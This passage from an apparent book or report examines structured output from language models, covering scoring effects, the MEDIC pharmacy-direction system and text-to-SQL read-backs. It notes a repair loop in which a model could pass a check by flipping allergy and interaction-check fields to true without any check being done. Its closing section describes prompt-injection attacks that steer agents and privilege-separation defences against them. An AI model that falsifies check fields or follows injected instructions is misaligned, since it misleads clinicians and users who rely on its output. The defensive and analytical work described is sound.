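Verma's result could also be explained by Llama working in prose before the JSON when asked for JSON. A lenient scorer would still find the right answer at the end. A grammar that requires the output to start with a brace would rule out the prose, so unless Llama moved its working into a field, it would have to answer immediately and would make more mistakes. Masking would then lower Llama's score under lenient scoring but could raise it under strict scoring.

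This is a conjecture, and Verma's book comes without the raw outputs or code needed to check it. Qwen3-8B scored 93.9% under enforcement, which suggests that the schema left room for intermediate steps. If so, Llama may not have used that room. Llama-3.1-8B also did no worse when Verma enforced a schema on function calls, which need few intermediate steps, so it is less likely that masking harms this model in general.

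Verma's other measurements show how easily the scoring method can change the result. Three rules for extracting the final number from identical Qwen3-8B outputs gave accuracies between 54.6% and 90.4%, a wider gap than Llama's 25.3 points. Verma's first run of the format experiment also seemed to show a 27-point effect from requesting JSON. In that run, the model gave its free answers with thinking mode on, so it wrote long reasoning before each visible answer, and most responses hit the length limit before reaching an answer. The effect disappeared when Verma turned thinking off.

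The effect of a required format is easier to see in models that already write valid JSON, because the scoring rule hardly affects them. Nguyen and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B to join the last letters of eight names, and it produced parseable JSON every time without enforcement. When the model put its working inside the JSON, its accuracy was 34.4% with or without enforcement. When it reasoned in prose first and then wrote JSON, also without enforcement, its accuracy was 38.7%.

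Masking can lower accuracy when it contradicts the prompt. Nguyen and colleagues asked four models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative", but let them output only substitutes such as "Good" and "Bad". Accuracy fell by about 6 to 9 points. A developer whose prompt and schema list different values could cause a similar drop.

None of these studies fully separates the possible causes. Asking for JSON changes the notation, moves the model's working into a field and usually shortens it, all at once. Verma's comparison can't separate the effect of the mask from that of the unknown schema. A decisive test would publish the schema, record how much working each model wrote and score the same outputs both strictly and leniently. It would also need tasks closer to the booking message, where "my Tuesday booking" may have two right answers, unlike a maths problem. Lee and colleagues expect smaller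 losses in simple extraction tasks.

### Working first, then filling in the fields

Letting the model work through the problem before it answers usually helps, and the simplest way to do this is to add a rationale field to the schema. Ray tried this on four small models, with only 20 examples for each type of task. The models answered 26.8% of questions correctly when the schema had only an answer field, and 36.5% when it also had a rationale field. Writing the rationale uses extra tokens.

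The working should come before the answer because the model writes the fields in order. If `answer` comes first, the model has already chosen by the time it writes `reason` and can only justify that choice. Lee and colleagues put the working first, as did Nguyen and colleagues, but neither group tested the reverse order, so their results don't show how much the order matters. For the booking message, the first field could list every reservation that might be "my Tuesday booking". If the model lists both B-417 and B-392, the software can ask the customer which one to cancel.

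A schema field for reasoning doesn't always prevent a required format from making answers worse. When Nguyen and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B to join the last letters of four names, it was right 2.0% of the time when it reasoned inside enforced JSON. It was right 71.0% of the time when it reasoned in ordinary text and the engine enforced the format only for the final answer. On GSM8K, the same change raised its accuracy from 71.8% to 77.8%. Qwen3-8B, however, did slightly better on the four-name task when it reasoned inside the JSON.

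This method, which some of the same researchers had proposed earlier, needs only one request. When the model is about to end its answer, the engine makes it write the JSON. Nguyen and colleagues report that this adds fewer than 15 tokens to the same output without masking. The total can still be much larger than for JSON alone, because models write out more of their working in prose. Qwen3.5-4B averaged 281 tokens on GSM8K with this method, compared with 164 in enforced JSON.

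A developer can also let the model answer freely, then reformat the answer in a second pass. This two-pass method significantly improved accuracy over writing the format directly in 42 of the 72 combinations of model, task and format that Lee and colleagues tested, and worsened it in two. The average gain was 6.8 points, and token use roughly doubled. The second pass can introduce errors of its own, as Tam and colleagues found with Llama 3 8B. The formatted answer can also score higher than the free answer, which suggests that the second pass sometimes changes the answer instead of copying it. A company that relies on this method can check for such changes by comparing the two versions.

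Thinking mode gave a larger average gain, 9.2 points, but was less reliable. It improved 43 of the 72 combinations and worsened 11, and it didn't close the gap in writing quality. It also needs a high token limit. When Verma capped Qwen3-8B at 256 tokens with thinking on, the model used them all for reasoning and wrote no answer.

After a model has worked out an answer, a tighter schema can help it copy the result correctly. In one four-name problem, a model correctly identified the last letters as o, y, a and a, then answered "oya". Requiring exactly four letters produced "oyaa". Rules like this raised scores by up to 17.4 points in tests by Nguyen and colleagues, but they work only if the developer knows in advance what a right answer must look like. Requiring one of the customer's real booking numbers would prevent a similar copying error, but it wouldn't stop the model from choosing the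 wrong flight.

Verma advises developers to compare accuracy with and without enforcement on the exact model and schema they plan to use. Ray also recommends tracking how often output that fits the schema is wrong. The travel company could have staff work out the intended booking for a sample of real messages, then compare their answers with the fields the model filled in.

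## Pharmacy directions: free text turned into checked fields

Doctors often send prescriptions electronically but type the directions as free text, such as "1 tab po q week". For every prescription, a pharmacy technician retypes the directions in plain English, a step called data entry, and a pharmacist checks the result against the original before the medicine goes out. *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* (Pais, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes MEDIC, a system that turns the doctor's words into fields, checks those fields and suggests a direction to the technician. The researchers tested it at Amazon Pharmacy in the US.

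### One direction, stage by stage

Suppose a doctor prescribes methotrexate, a rheumatoid arthritis drug that patients take once a week, and writes "1 tab po q week", where "po" means by mouth.

| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Doctor's text | 1 tab po q week |
| Normalisation | 1 tablet by mouth once weekly |
| Extraction | Dose: 1 tablet. Route: by mouth. Frequency: once weekly |
| Assembly | Take 1 tablet by mouth once weekly |
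| Safety rules | No rule is broken, so the technician sees the suggestion |
| Technician | Accepts the suggestion, edits it or types a different direction |
| Pharmacist | Approves the direction or sends it back |

Normalisation uses hundreds of rules, based on pharmacists' knowledge, to expand abbreviations and correct misspellings. For extraction, MEDIC uses DistilBERT, a small language model that labels the words in its input rather than generating text. It therefore doesn't need constrained decoding and can't output a dose that isn't in its input, although it can mislabel a word.

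MEDIC assembles directions using a medication catalogue that combines two public US drug databases with Amazon's own. For each drug, the catalogue lists the components a direction needs and, for some of them, the usual value. The doctor in this example left out the verb, so MEDIC adds "take" from the catalogue. It can fill in the verb because that depends on the medicine, which the pharmacy knows, but it doesn't guess the frequency because that is the doctor's decision.

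Pharmacists and quality specialists helped write five safety rules. MEDIC makes no suggestion if:

- an extracted component conflicts with the catalogue
- any component has more than one value
- there is a dose but no verb, for drugs that need one
- there is no frequency
- the medicine is a tablet or capsule and there is no dose.

These are domain rules, and most depend on the particular drug, so a fixed schema could not express them. If the doctor writes only "1 tab po", the rules block the suggestion because the frequency is missing. If the extraction model labels "apply" as the verb for a tablet, they block it because the verb conflicts with the catalogue. The rules also block some correct directions. "Take one tablet in the morning and two before bedtime" contains two doses and two frequencies, but MEDIC was trained on directions with one of each, so the technician has to type it without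 help.

Surescripts, a US electronic prescribing network, tries to prevent some of these gaps earlier by telling prescribers to write "take 1 tablet by mouth daily" instead of "daily".

### A wrong frequency that passes

If "weekly" becomes "daily", the direction still has exactly one frequency, and a common one. For methotrexate, this mistake can cause a severe shortage of blood cells and even death. The safety rules would stop the mistake only if the catalogue listed a frequency for the drug, and for many drugs it lists values for only a few components.

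MEDIC's second function, called flagging, extracts the components of both the doctor's text and the direction as the technician types it, then warns the technician if they differ. This can catch a mistake the technician introduces, but not one in the doctor's text that the technician copies.

| How "weekly" becomes "daily" | Safety rules | Flagging |
|---|---|---|
| The technician mistypes it | Not used, because they check only suggestions | Warns of the difference |
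| The doctor writes "daily" by mistake | Pass, unless the catalogue lists a frequency | No difference to find |
| MEDIC misreads the doctor's text | Pass, unless the catalogue lists a frequency | No difference if the technician accepts the suggestion |

In the last case, flagging fails because it uses the same normalisation and extraction as the suggestion, so it would make the same error with the doctor's text. A technician who noticed the problem and typed "weekly" would get a warning. The pharmacist can catch all three errors, because they know that patients don't take methotrexate for arthritis every day and can call the doctor.

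Pais and colleagues tested MEDIC's flagging on 795 past errors that pharmacists had sent back. It flagged 95.1% of them and missed about 39. Every direction in the test was wrong, so the result doesn't show how often MEDIC would warn technicians about correct ones. The researchers say that flagging performed differently in live use, where they couldn't measure it accurately because technicians keep changing the text as they type.

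### Training data and rival systems

The data came from about 1.6 million directions that Amazon Pharmacy processed in a year, each paired with the version a pharmacist approved. Specialists labelled the components in 1,000 of them, and the researchers used the patterns and phrases in this set to generate 10,000 artificial directions for training. Trained on only the 1,000 real examples, the extraction model scored about 0.70 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong labels and missed components. With the artificial ones, it scored above 0.99 and mislabelled six of 160,484 items, four of them frequencies. But the researchers generated the test directions in the same way as the training ones, so real prescriptions may be harder.

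The researchers compared MEDIC's suggestions with those of two other systems on 1,200 real prescriptions. One was T5, a Google language model they had trained on 1.5 million pairs to translate a doctor's direction directly into a finished one. The other was Claude 2.1, a general-purpose Anthropic model given up to ten examples in its prompt. Reviewers counted the suggestions with errors serious enough that a pharmacist would have to send them back.

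| Errors relative to MEDIC | Ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| T5, all prescriptions | 1.51 | 1.03 to 2.31 |
| T5, only where MEDIC made a suggestion | 0.58 | 0.33 to 0.92 |
| Claude 2.1, all prescriptions | 4.38 | 3.13 to 6.64 |

MEDIC made a suggestion for about 80% of the prescriptions, a figure that Amazon rounded to the nearest 20% for confidentiality. On these, T5 made fewer errors than MEDIC. T5 did worse overall because it also made suggestions for the prescriptions that MEDIC's rules had blocked, and its confidence score remained misleadingly high on them. The ratios imply that about 60% of T5's errors were in this small group. MEDIC's advantage therefore came from blocking suggestions for these prescriptions, and a developer could probably make T5 safer by adding similar rules.

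The comparison counts a blocked suggestion as error-free, but a technician still has to type that direction and can also make mistakes. Technicians may be most likely to make mistakes on the difficult prescriptions that MEDIC leaves to them.

Claude also made 5.87 times as many clinically severe errors as MEDIC (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 19.0), including an extra bedtime dose of insulin that could have killed a patient. MEDIC and T5 made few severe errors and did not differ significantly. However, the researchers prompted Claude only for a direction, with no information about the drug and no option to decline. When they added details from the catalogue in a small test with ten invented prescriptions, Claude and two other general-purpose models improved, although they still failed on some complex cases. The prompt may therefore explain part of the measured gap.

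Automatic measures of text similarity would have missed much of this. They scored T5 slightly higher, and they barely distinguish "every 4 hours" from "every 12 hours". Mohsen Bayati, one of MEDIC's developers, says in Stanford University's *AI ‘copilot’ reduces prescription errors that put patients at risk* (2025) that models also aren't penalised much in training for small errors such as changing a weekly dose to a daily one.

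### The live test

A near miss is an error that staff catch and correct before it reaches the patient. At Amazon Pharmacy, the near-miss rate was the share of directions that pharmacists judged wrong and sent back to data entry. The researchers replaced the pharmacy's suggestion software, which combined rules and machine learning, with MEDIC and compared results before and after the change.

| Measure | Change with MEDIC | 95% confidence interval |
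|---|---|---|
| Near misses in directions | Down 33% | 26% to 40% |
| Prescriptions with a suggestion | Up 18.3% | 17.8% to 18.9% |
| Suggestions that technicians adopted | Up 28.5% | 28.1% to 29.0% |
| Adopted suggestions that technicians then edited | Down 44.3% | 43.2% to 45.4% |

The summary of *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* on AHRQ PSNet, the US patient-safety agency's website, incorrectly gives the reduction in near misses as 3%. The paper reports 33% in both its abstract and its results, and 3% is far outside the confidence interval.

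Pais and colleagues report only the relative change, so a 33% reduction could mean that pharmacists sent back 20 directions in every 1,000 instead of 30, or two instead of three. The test also had no group of technicians using the old software at the same time, so staffing, the mix of prescriptions or anything else that changed between the two periods could have affected the result. The confidence interval doesn't account for such changes.

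Near misses have another weakness as a measure of safety. They exclude errors that pharmacists overlook, so the count falls if technicians make fewer errors or if pharmacists catch fewer of them. Technicians accepted more suggestions and edited fewer, which could mean that the suggestions were better or that technicians trusted them too much. A second pharmacist could settle the question by rechecking a random sample of approved directions without knowing which software had produced them. Pais and colleagues argue that near misses probably have the same causes as the errors that reach patients, but they did not measure harm or ask patients about their directions.

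The pharmacy used its staff's decisions to improve the system. If a technician rejected or substantially changed a suggestion, or a pharmacist sent back one that the technician had adopted, the prescription went into a review queue. Specialists looked for the cause and updated the catalogue or the training data.

Even perfect directions would prevent only some medication errors. In *Using AI to improve medication safety*, a commentary in the same journal, Westbrook, Wabe and Raban (2024) accept that language models can put prescriptions into plain English but argue that reducing errors for patients will take measures that "go further". Pais and colleagues cite figures that support this argument, with more than 75% of medication errors arising when doctors prescribe medicines or when someone gives or takes them. A patient can still receive a clear label for the wrong drug or misread a correct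 label.

MEDIC's results also date from 2024, when DistilBERT and T5 were already several years old, and much stronger models have since replaced Claude 2.1. The error ratios don't show how a current model would compare, especially one with access to the catalogue and permission to leave a field empty.

### Plausible errors in newer studies

Researchers have since tested newer language models on similar tasks, though not the strongest models of 2026. The tested models still sometimes produce a value that is valid for its field but changes the dose.

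In *Approaches for extracting daily dosage from free-text prescription signatures in heart failure*, Haaker, Choi and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, with RxSig, a rule-based program that one of them had written. They tested both on 30% of 29,835 directions. GPT-4o extracted more correct daily doses (7,051 against 6,845) but also more wrong ones (179 against 71). RxSig makes fewer errors partly because it marks a direction as unread if its rules don't account for every number in it. A person can then check that direction.

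Bobkova, Zanella-Calzada and colleagues (2025) tested two systems on French directions in *Structuration Automatique de la Posologie en Français*. A fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash reached 84% accuracy, and an older pipeline of rules and smaller models reached 85%. They got 91% by running the pipeline first, running Gemini only when the pipeline's confidence was below 0.8, and keeping the answer with the higher confidence. Haaker and colleagues suggest a more cautious combination for extracting daily doses, in which a language model handles only the directions that RxSig can't read with confidence, and its output is flagged for a person to review.

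Fei, Turali and colleagues (2025) used constrained decoding to extract prescriptions for opioid addiction from the records of five clinics (*Customizing Open-Source LLMs for Quantitative Medication Attribute Extraction across Heterogeneous EHR Systems*). Their best model produced usable output for 93.4% of records, and 93.0% of that output was entirely correct, so it got about 87% of all records entirely correct.

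Each of these studies contains a misreading that a simple type check would accept:

| Original text | Model's reading | Check that could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Take 1/2 tablet (50 mg) by mouth every day | 25 mg a day | Multiply the number of tablets by the strength in the catalogue |
| Two capsules in the morning and evening (in French) | Two capsules once a day | Count the times of day in the text |
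| 250 g | 250 tablets or films a day | Check the unit and set a plausible maximum |

Fei and colleagues added the last check after reviewing the errors with experts. Such checks usually come from mistakes someone has already noticed, so they are less useful against new ones.

A missing order is harder to catch because it leaves no field to check. *Overview of the MEDIQA-OE 2025 Shared Task on Medical Order Extraction* (Corbeil, Ben Abacha and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which six teams extracted medication, test and follow-up orders from 100 conversations between doctors and patients. The winning team used GPT-4 with constrained decoding and scored 81.8% on a measure that penalises both missed and invented orders. A doctor who reviews only the extracted list could easily approve it without noticing that a blood test is missing.

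### Rules that hide the problem

A rule can also make an output look better than it is. Fei and colleagues filled in the drug's usual daily quantity when records lacked key information, as about 20% did at one of the clinics they studied. That may be acceptable for estimating how long thousands of patients had medication. On a label, it would replace a doctor's missing instruction with a guess, so MEDIC stops when the frequency is missing.

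In *Closed-Loop Validation-Repair for Healthcare Interoperability*, Shen (2026) validated the output of three small models on 320 invented clinical cases and returned any errors to the model for up to three more attempts. The share of outputs that followed the rules rose from 89.0% to 99.0%. Many of the corrections were harmless. For example, the validator rejected "BD", a common abbreviation for twice a day outside the US, until the model wrote the American "BID".

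The same rules required two fields confirming that someone had checked for allergies and drug interactions, and both had to be `true`. If the model output `false`, it got an error message and another try, and the easiest way to pass was to change the value, whether or not anyone had done the checks. A hospital could avoid this problem by having its own software fill in the fields from the record of a completed check. Shen did not assess whether the outputs were clinically correct, so the 99.0% does not measure that.

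## Database questions: showing the user what was understood

In a text-to-SQL system, a language model turns a plain-language question about a company database into a query in SQL, the language most databases use. The person asking usually can't read SQL, so they can't check the query against their question the way a pharmacist can check a finished direction against what the doctor wrote. If the query doesn't run, the user sees an error, but if it runs and answers a slightly different question, the user gets a number or a list that looks as good as the right one. A read-back of the query in ordinary language may be the only part of the process that the user can judge.

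### Before language models

In 1974 Codd, the IBM computer scientist who created the relational approach to databases, proposed Rendezvous, a system that would restate a user's query in English before running it. He meant it for "casual users" without computer training. In *Codd's Dream*, jpmonteiro finds the same aim in that year's paper on SEQUEL, the language that became SQL.

Speech systems needed read-backs because they often misheard people. An explicit confirmation requires an answer, as in "You want to fly on Friday. Is that right?" An implicit confirmation mentions the value and moves on, as in "Flying on Friday. What time would you like to leave?" Implicit confirmation is faster, but Nuance's *Requesting confirmation*, a guide for developers of speech applications, warns that users may not notice an error or may be unsure how to correct it. *Corrections in Spoken Dialogue Systems*,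 by Litman, Hirschberg and Swerts, also reports that users get confused when a system presents wrong information as correct. In *A comparison of confirmation styles for error handling*, Sagawa, Mitamura and Nyberg (2004) found that users preferred a single confirmation at the end if nothing had gone wrong, and explicit confirmation if something had. But a system that has misheard someone often doesn't detect the mistake in time to choose the better style.

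### One question, two periods

Suppose a manager at the travel company asks on 7 October 2026 for "customers who bought last year". She may mean the previous calendar year or the past twelve months, which overlap by less than three months.

| | Previous calendar year | Past twelve months |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in the query | 1 January to 31 December 2025 | 7 October 2025 to 6 October 2026 |
| Ana, who bought on 3 March 2025 | Included | Left out |
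| Ben, who bought on 20 November 2025 | Included | Included |
| Chloe, who bought on 14 May 2026 | Left out | Included |
| Number of customers | 2 | 2 |

If the user wanted figures for 2025, the reply "Customers with a purchase from 7 October 2025 to 6 October 2026" lets her see the mistake, and she can check the two dates without knowing any SQL. "Here are the customers who bought last year" would hide it, just as "your Tuesday booking" did for the flights.

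The result is a poorer guide to how the system interpreted the question. Both queries find two customers, so a manager who asked only for the number couldn't tell the queries apart. Sample rows might not help, since Ben's purchase fits both periods. A developer who adds them should choose rows that match only one interpretation, such as Ana's or Chloe's.

A query about a period also has to use the right kind of date. *ARCS* (Hu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a set of ambiguous database questions, includes a request for each nation's total revenue "in 1995". The database has four dates that could be used to place a sale in that year, including the order date and the date of receipt. The travel company stores both purchase and departure dates, so its read-back should name the one the query uses.

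Counts need a unit for the same reason. Xu, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, examined BIRD, a widely used collection of database questions with reference queries. One question asks how many people with a certain diagnosis have a normal protein level. The reference query returns 780, the number of lab records, but those records belong to 37 patients. A reader who wanted the number of patients would notice the mismatch if the answer were "780 lab records" instead of just "780".

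### Writing the read-back from the query

A system could generate the read-back from the manager's question or from the query it is about to run. If it uses the question, it might tell her "customers who bought in 2025" while the query covers the past twelve months. She would then approve a sentence that has no effect on what the database returns.

Smaller errors can also go unnoticed. Suppose the purchase date includes a time, and the query asks for purchases between `2025-01-01` and `2025-12-31`. Many databases interpret the second date as midnight at the start of 31 December, so the query drops almost all of that day's sales. A read-back based on the question would still give the period as 2025, but one based on the query would end at "31 December 2025, 00:00", which might lead the manager to notice that the last day's sales are missing.

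Ordinary code can write such a description without a language model. Xu and colleagues built a program that describes a query's filters, groups, formulas, limits, ties and treatment of missing values, and always gives the same text for the same SQL. When they gave four models this description of the reference query instead of the original BIRD question, accuracy rose from 49–74% to 96–100%, so the description contained nearly everything the models needed to reproduce the query. It would be too long for most users to read each time, but a developer could put the dates, filters and counting unit in one sentence and leave the rest behind a "details" button.

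A model can also describe its own query, usually accurately. When the four models stated their interpretation, it matched the SQL in 99% to 100% of responses, according to a fifth model acting as judge. The bigger danger is that a model leaves out a choice the user would have wanted to know about. Code can print every filter, including those the model would omit.

The system needs to show a new read-back after the user corrects something. Many systems have a model rewrite the original request to include the correction. Xu and colleagues compared this with leaving the request unchanged and adding a clause, such as "Divide the average price by the average duration." Accuracy on 363 queries was 80.7% with the added clause and 8.5 to 10.5 percentage points lower with two kinds of rewrite. The rewrites usually kept the user's correction but lost something else, such as a formula or an output column.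 A manager who checks only the corrected dates could miss the new error.

### Choices that models leave out

To find out how often models leave out a choice, Xu and colleagues wrote 204 sets of three requests. One request in each set left a calculation open, and the other two each specified one way to do it. For example, "average rental price per day" can mean two things. If two films cost $6 each to rent, one for two days and one for six, their daily prices of $3 and $1 average $2.00. Dividing the average price by the average rental period of four days gives $1.50.

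The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The prompt included instructions to state any important assumption and to provide SQL for other interpretations that the request supported, but the models mentioned the open choice in only 38% to 70% of the sets. In sets where a model could answer both specific requests correctly, it gave both answers to the open request between 15% (GPT-6 Luna) and 58% (Sonnet) of the time.

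The models did especially poorly on ties. If two superheroes are equally tall, "Who is the tallest superhero?" could return one or both, but no model returned both interpretations in more than one of the 22 sets about ties. The choice appears only in the SQL, as a limit of one row. Hu and colleagues use a standing instruction to return all tied items. A company could set a similar rule for any choice that comes up often, including whether "last year" means the calendar year. The read-back should still print the dates, because a new employee may not know the rule.

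Ordinary benchmarks don't penalise a model for failing to state how it interpreted an ambiguous question. They compare its result with that of a single reference query, which also relies on one unstated interpretation. Xu and colleagues found 79 BIRD questions with two valid interpretations that give different answers. The models scored 25% on these questions under the usual rule and 57% when either interpretation counted as correct.

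### Whether people catch wrong queries

Studies from 2023 and 2024, which used models that are now old, gave people more help than a one-sentence read-back. *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (2024) compared four ways to find and repair errors: editing the SQL directly, reading a step-by-step explanation linked to words in the question, viewing a diagram of the query, and talking to a dialogue system. The 26 participants were 20 to 30 years old and came from one US university, and only nine were SQL novices, so the results are weak evidence of how a company's older office staff would do.

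*Interactive Text-to-SQL Generation via Editable Step-by-Step Explanations* (2023) tested STEPS, a tool that explains a query in steps the user can edit. For the manager's question, the first step might be "Keep purchases from 7 October 2025 to 6 October 2026" and the second "List each customer once". She could correct the dates in the first step without changing the second. The study compared STEPS with two earlier tools: DIY, which also explains queries in steps, and MISP, which asks the user questions.

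| Average per participant | MISP | DIY | STEPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 3.0 | 5.4 | 6.7 |
| Completed with the right query | 1.7 | 3.5 | 5.7 |
| Completed with a wrong query | 1.3 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| Tasks skipped | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Participants accepted a wrong query in about one in seven of the tasks they completed with STEPS, a third of those with DIY and more than two fifths of those with MISP. It is less clear how many errors they caught, because some of the correct queries they accepted may have been correct from the start. Experience with SQL made little difference to the results with any of the tools.

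*SQLucid* (2024) combined editable steps with intermediate results. In its user study, the gap between non-experts and experts was much smaller when they used it. Intermediate results give the user a second way to spot an error. If the manager missed the dates in the first step, she might still notice Chloe's purchase from May 2026 in the rows below it.

### Asking before answering

Newer benchmarks test whether a model can ask the user what an unclear request means. *BIRD-INTERACT* (Huo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) has 600 main tasks, each with an unclear first request and a follow-up. The researchers created most of the ambiguity by making clear requests vague or removing facts from the accompanying documentation. A language model simulates the user and answers the tested model's questions.

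In the version with a fixed conversation, GPT-5 completed 8.67% of tasks and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of seven models, completed 16.33%. In the version where models decided for themselves when to question the user or explore the database, GPT-5 did best, at 17.00%. The scores are for 2025 models on long tasks that include changing data, so they don't show how often a current assistant would get a simple question wrong. When Huo and colleagues gave GPT-5 the clarifying conversations of two other models, it wrote significantly more correct queries than it did after its own, which is evidence that asking is a separate skill from writing queries.

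The simulated user can distort such scores. Conventional simulators answered up to 67.4% of the questions they should have refused, such as requests for the solution. Huo and colleagues reduced this rate to as low as 2.7% by making the simulator classify each question before answering it. With GPT-4o as the simulator, this also raised the correlation between models' scores with simulated users and their scores with human users from 0.61 to 0.84, but both correlations were calculated from only seven models.

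ARCS, the benchmark by Hu and colleagues, has more recent scores. It contains 311 tasks based on 101 questions about unmodified databases. The system lists the unclear phrases with their possible meanings, a simulated user selects the intended ones, and the system writes the query. The table shows results for five of the models.

| Model | Found every ambiguity | Found every ambiguity and raised no false ones | Right query when told the meaning | Right query after asking |
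|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 59.2% | 0.0% | 67.5% | 57.9% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.8% | 9.3% | 74.6% | 51.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 26.4% | 13.8% | 65.3% | 44.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 22.5% | 8.0% | 67.9% | 38.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 16.7% | 1.6% | 52.1% | 26.1% |

GPT-6 Sol is newer than GPT-5 and better at writing SQL, but it finds fewer ambiguities and ends up with fewer correct queries. However, every list of ambiguities GPT-5 produced contained at least one error. Unlike a simulated user, a real one may stop reading the options if they have to keep rejecting false ambiguities.

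Some false choices involve dates. Hu and colleagues describe one case in which a model offered two options that cover the same fifteen months: the last quarter of 1996 plus all of 1997, and an unbroken period with the same start and end dates. The benchmark doesn't test the manager's question, however, because Hu and colleagues excluded phrases such as "last year", for which the correct query would change over time.

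### Asking a question or showing an interpretation

Commercial assistants use both approaches. According to Xu and colleagues, when Snowflake's Cortex Analyst classifies a question as ambiguous, it offers alternatives instead of an answer. Otherwise, it answers and states its interpretation, which works like an implicit confirmation. Databricks' Genie asks for clarification when the people who set it up have told it to.

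An assistant can also answer every likely interpretation at once. For the manager, it could show the list for 2025 followed by the list for the past twelve months, with the dates above each. Xu and colleagues tested a method that decides whether a request is ambiguous, then answers up to four interpretations separately. In a simulation in which one request in five was ambiguous, users needed 35 fewer turns per 100 requests than with an assistant that asked first. They also got the right answer to about nine more requests per 100.

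That comparison favours showing interpretations, because the simulated user always recognises the intended one. A busy manager might copy the first list without looking at the second. The researchers also rebuilt the assistants' behaviour from documentation instead of testing the products.

Showing every interpretation becomes impractical when a request contains several ambiguities. The ARCS revenue question doesn't specify whether revenue is before or after discounts, whether it includes returned items, or whether "nation" refers to the customer or the supplier. With the four possible dates, that makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 32 interpretations. Hu and colleagues compared three ways to narrow them down, using OpenAI's o4-mini. They estimated the user's effort from how much text the simulated user had to read and write.

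| Method | Right query | User effort |
|---|---|---|
| Questions in conversation | 43.7% | 34 |
| One conversational question at most | 31.5% | 20 |
| Choosing from complete interpretations | 28.9% | 39 |
| A separate multiple-choice question for each ambiguity | 42.4% | 18 |

Multiple-choice questions took about half the effort of an unlimited conversation and were nearly as accurate. In a small additional study, real people also reported less mental demand and frustration with them. The questions also show the user the possible meanings and let them compare the results of different choices. For example, a user who had never thought about returned items would find out that they matter.

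Many clarifying questions are unnecessary because every answer leads to the same result. *AskWise* (Liang, Mei and Fan, 2026) describes a system that runs the possible queries first and asks about a choice only if changing it alone changes the answer. In tests on sales questions with one unclear term and three uncertain decisions about duplicate records, asking about everything took four questions per request, 79% of them irrelevant. The system averaged about 0.8 questions per request and was always right. Running only one possible query gave the wrong answer in 580 of 1,920 cases. In these tests, the user always answered truthfully and the intended query was always among the candidates, which a real system can't guarantee.

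When two interpretations give the same result, a misunderstanding can also go unnoticed until the data changes. In an example from Liang and colleagues, three completed orders total $100 and a pending order has no amount yet. "Total revenue" is $100 whether or not it includes pending orders. Once someone enters $50 for the pending order, the interpretation that includes it gives $150, while the other still gives $100. In a separate test of 1,206 pairs of competing queries, 424 pairs gave the same answer until the researchers swapped two values in the database. They made the swap deliberately, so ordinary updates may reveal differences in fewer pairs. For a one-off question, the system can skip asking about a choice that doesn't affect the current answer. If the manager saves the query as a monthly report, the system should ask which interpretation she wants, or at least keep the one it used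 printed above the figures.

Reading a database doesn't change it, so an assistant can show an answer before the user confirms what the question meant. But if the manager asks to delete the accounts of customers who didn't buy last year, running both interpretations would delete both Ana's account and Chloe's. The system can still look up both lists, but it has to ask her which period she means before deleting any accounts, so the read-back becomes part of an approval screen.

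## Three agents that pass on numbers and fixed choices instead of text

The manager in the database example wrote her own question, but an agent that reads product reviews, incoming email or bug reports acts on text by strangers, who may use prompt injection to steer it. Detection software can miss attacks that use new wording. A safer approach is to assume that a model reading hostile text may follow any instructions in it, and to limit what that model can do.

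Developers do this by splitting the agent in two. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but cannot choose actions, which are left to a privileged model that never reads the text. The privileged model usually still needs some information from the text, such as what is wrong when it has to fix a bug. Jacob and colleagues, most of them at Berkeley, let the quarantined model pass on only integers, decimals, true/false values and choices from a list the developer fixed in advance. They call this type-directed privilege separation and the set of typed fields a handoff.

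For the customer with the Tuesday booking, a quarantined model could read her inbox and return a single field whose permitted values are `B-417`, `B-392` and null. A hostile email might make the model choose `B-392`, but it could not make the model request a refund to a stranger's card, because that is not a permitted value.

### From sealed variables to typed fields

Willison (2023) proposed the split between a privileged and a quarantined model in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. Ordinary software, which he calls the controller, sits between them and stores untrusted text in variables. If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the privileged model instructs the controller to fetch the email into one variable, have the quarantined model summarise it into another, and display the result. The privileged model receives only the variables' names. Willison allowed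 one exception, in which the quarantined model could sort text into a fixed set of categories and the controller could pass on the category after validating it. Jacob and colleagues turned that exception into a general method and tested it.

A variable that the privileged model can't read may still contain the wrong value. Willison (2025) explains this flaw, which researchers at Google DeepMind found in his design, in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model extracts the address, but anyone who can edit the notes can make it extract a different one. The privileged model will then send the document there without seeing the address.

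DeepMind's system, CaMeL, has the privileged model write the whole plan as code before any model reads the notes. A program called an interpreter then runs the code and tags each value with its sources and permitted readers, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks a policy. The address came from the notes, so the interpreter can refuse to use it or ask the user. Someone has to write and maintain these policies, and frequent questions can cause approval fatigue.

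*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system that also labels values by their origin, but its privileged model plans one step at a time. Suppose the user wants a calendar event if any of three emails asks for a meeting. The privileged model gets a true/false answer from the quarantined one. If the answer is true, the quarantined model extracts the details into a variable that the privileged model doesn't read. Costa and colleagues rank output types by how much information they can carry, from true/false to fixed lists to free text. A policy can then let a true/false answer from an untrusted email influence an action without letting a sentence from the same email do so.

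In tests with GPT-4o, FIDES with its policies switched on let no real attacks through, while an unprotected agent let through 152. When there were no attacks, FIDES completed 41% to 59% of tasks in the four test environments, compared with 70% to 99% for the unprotected agent. Costa and colleagues left constrained decoding out of these tests, so the results don't show how well restricted output types work, but the experiments by Jacob and colleagues do.

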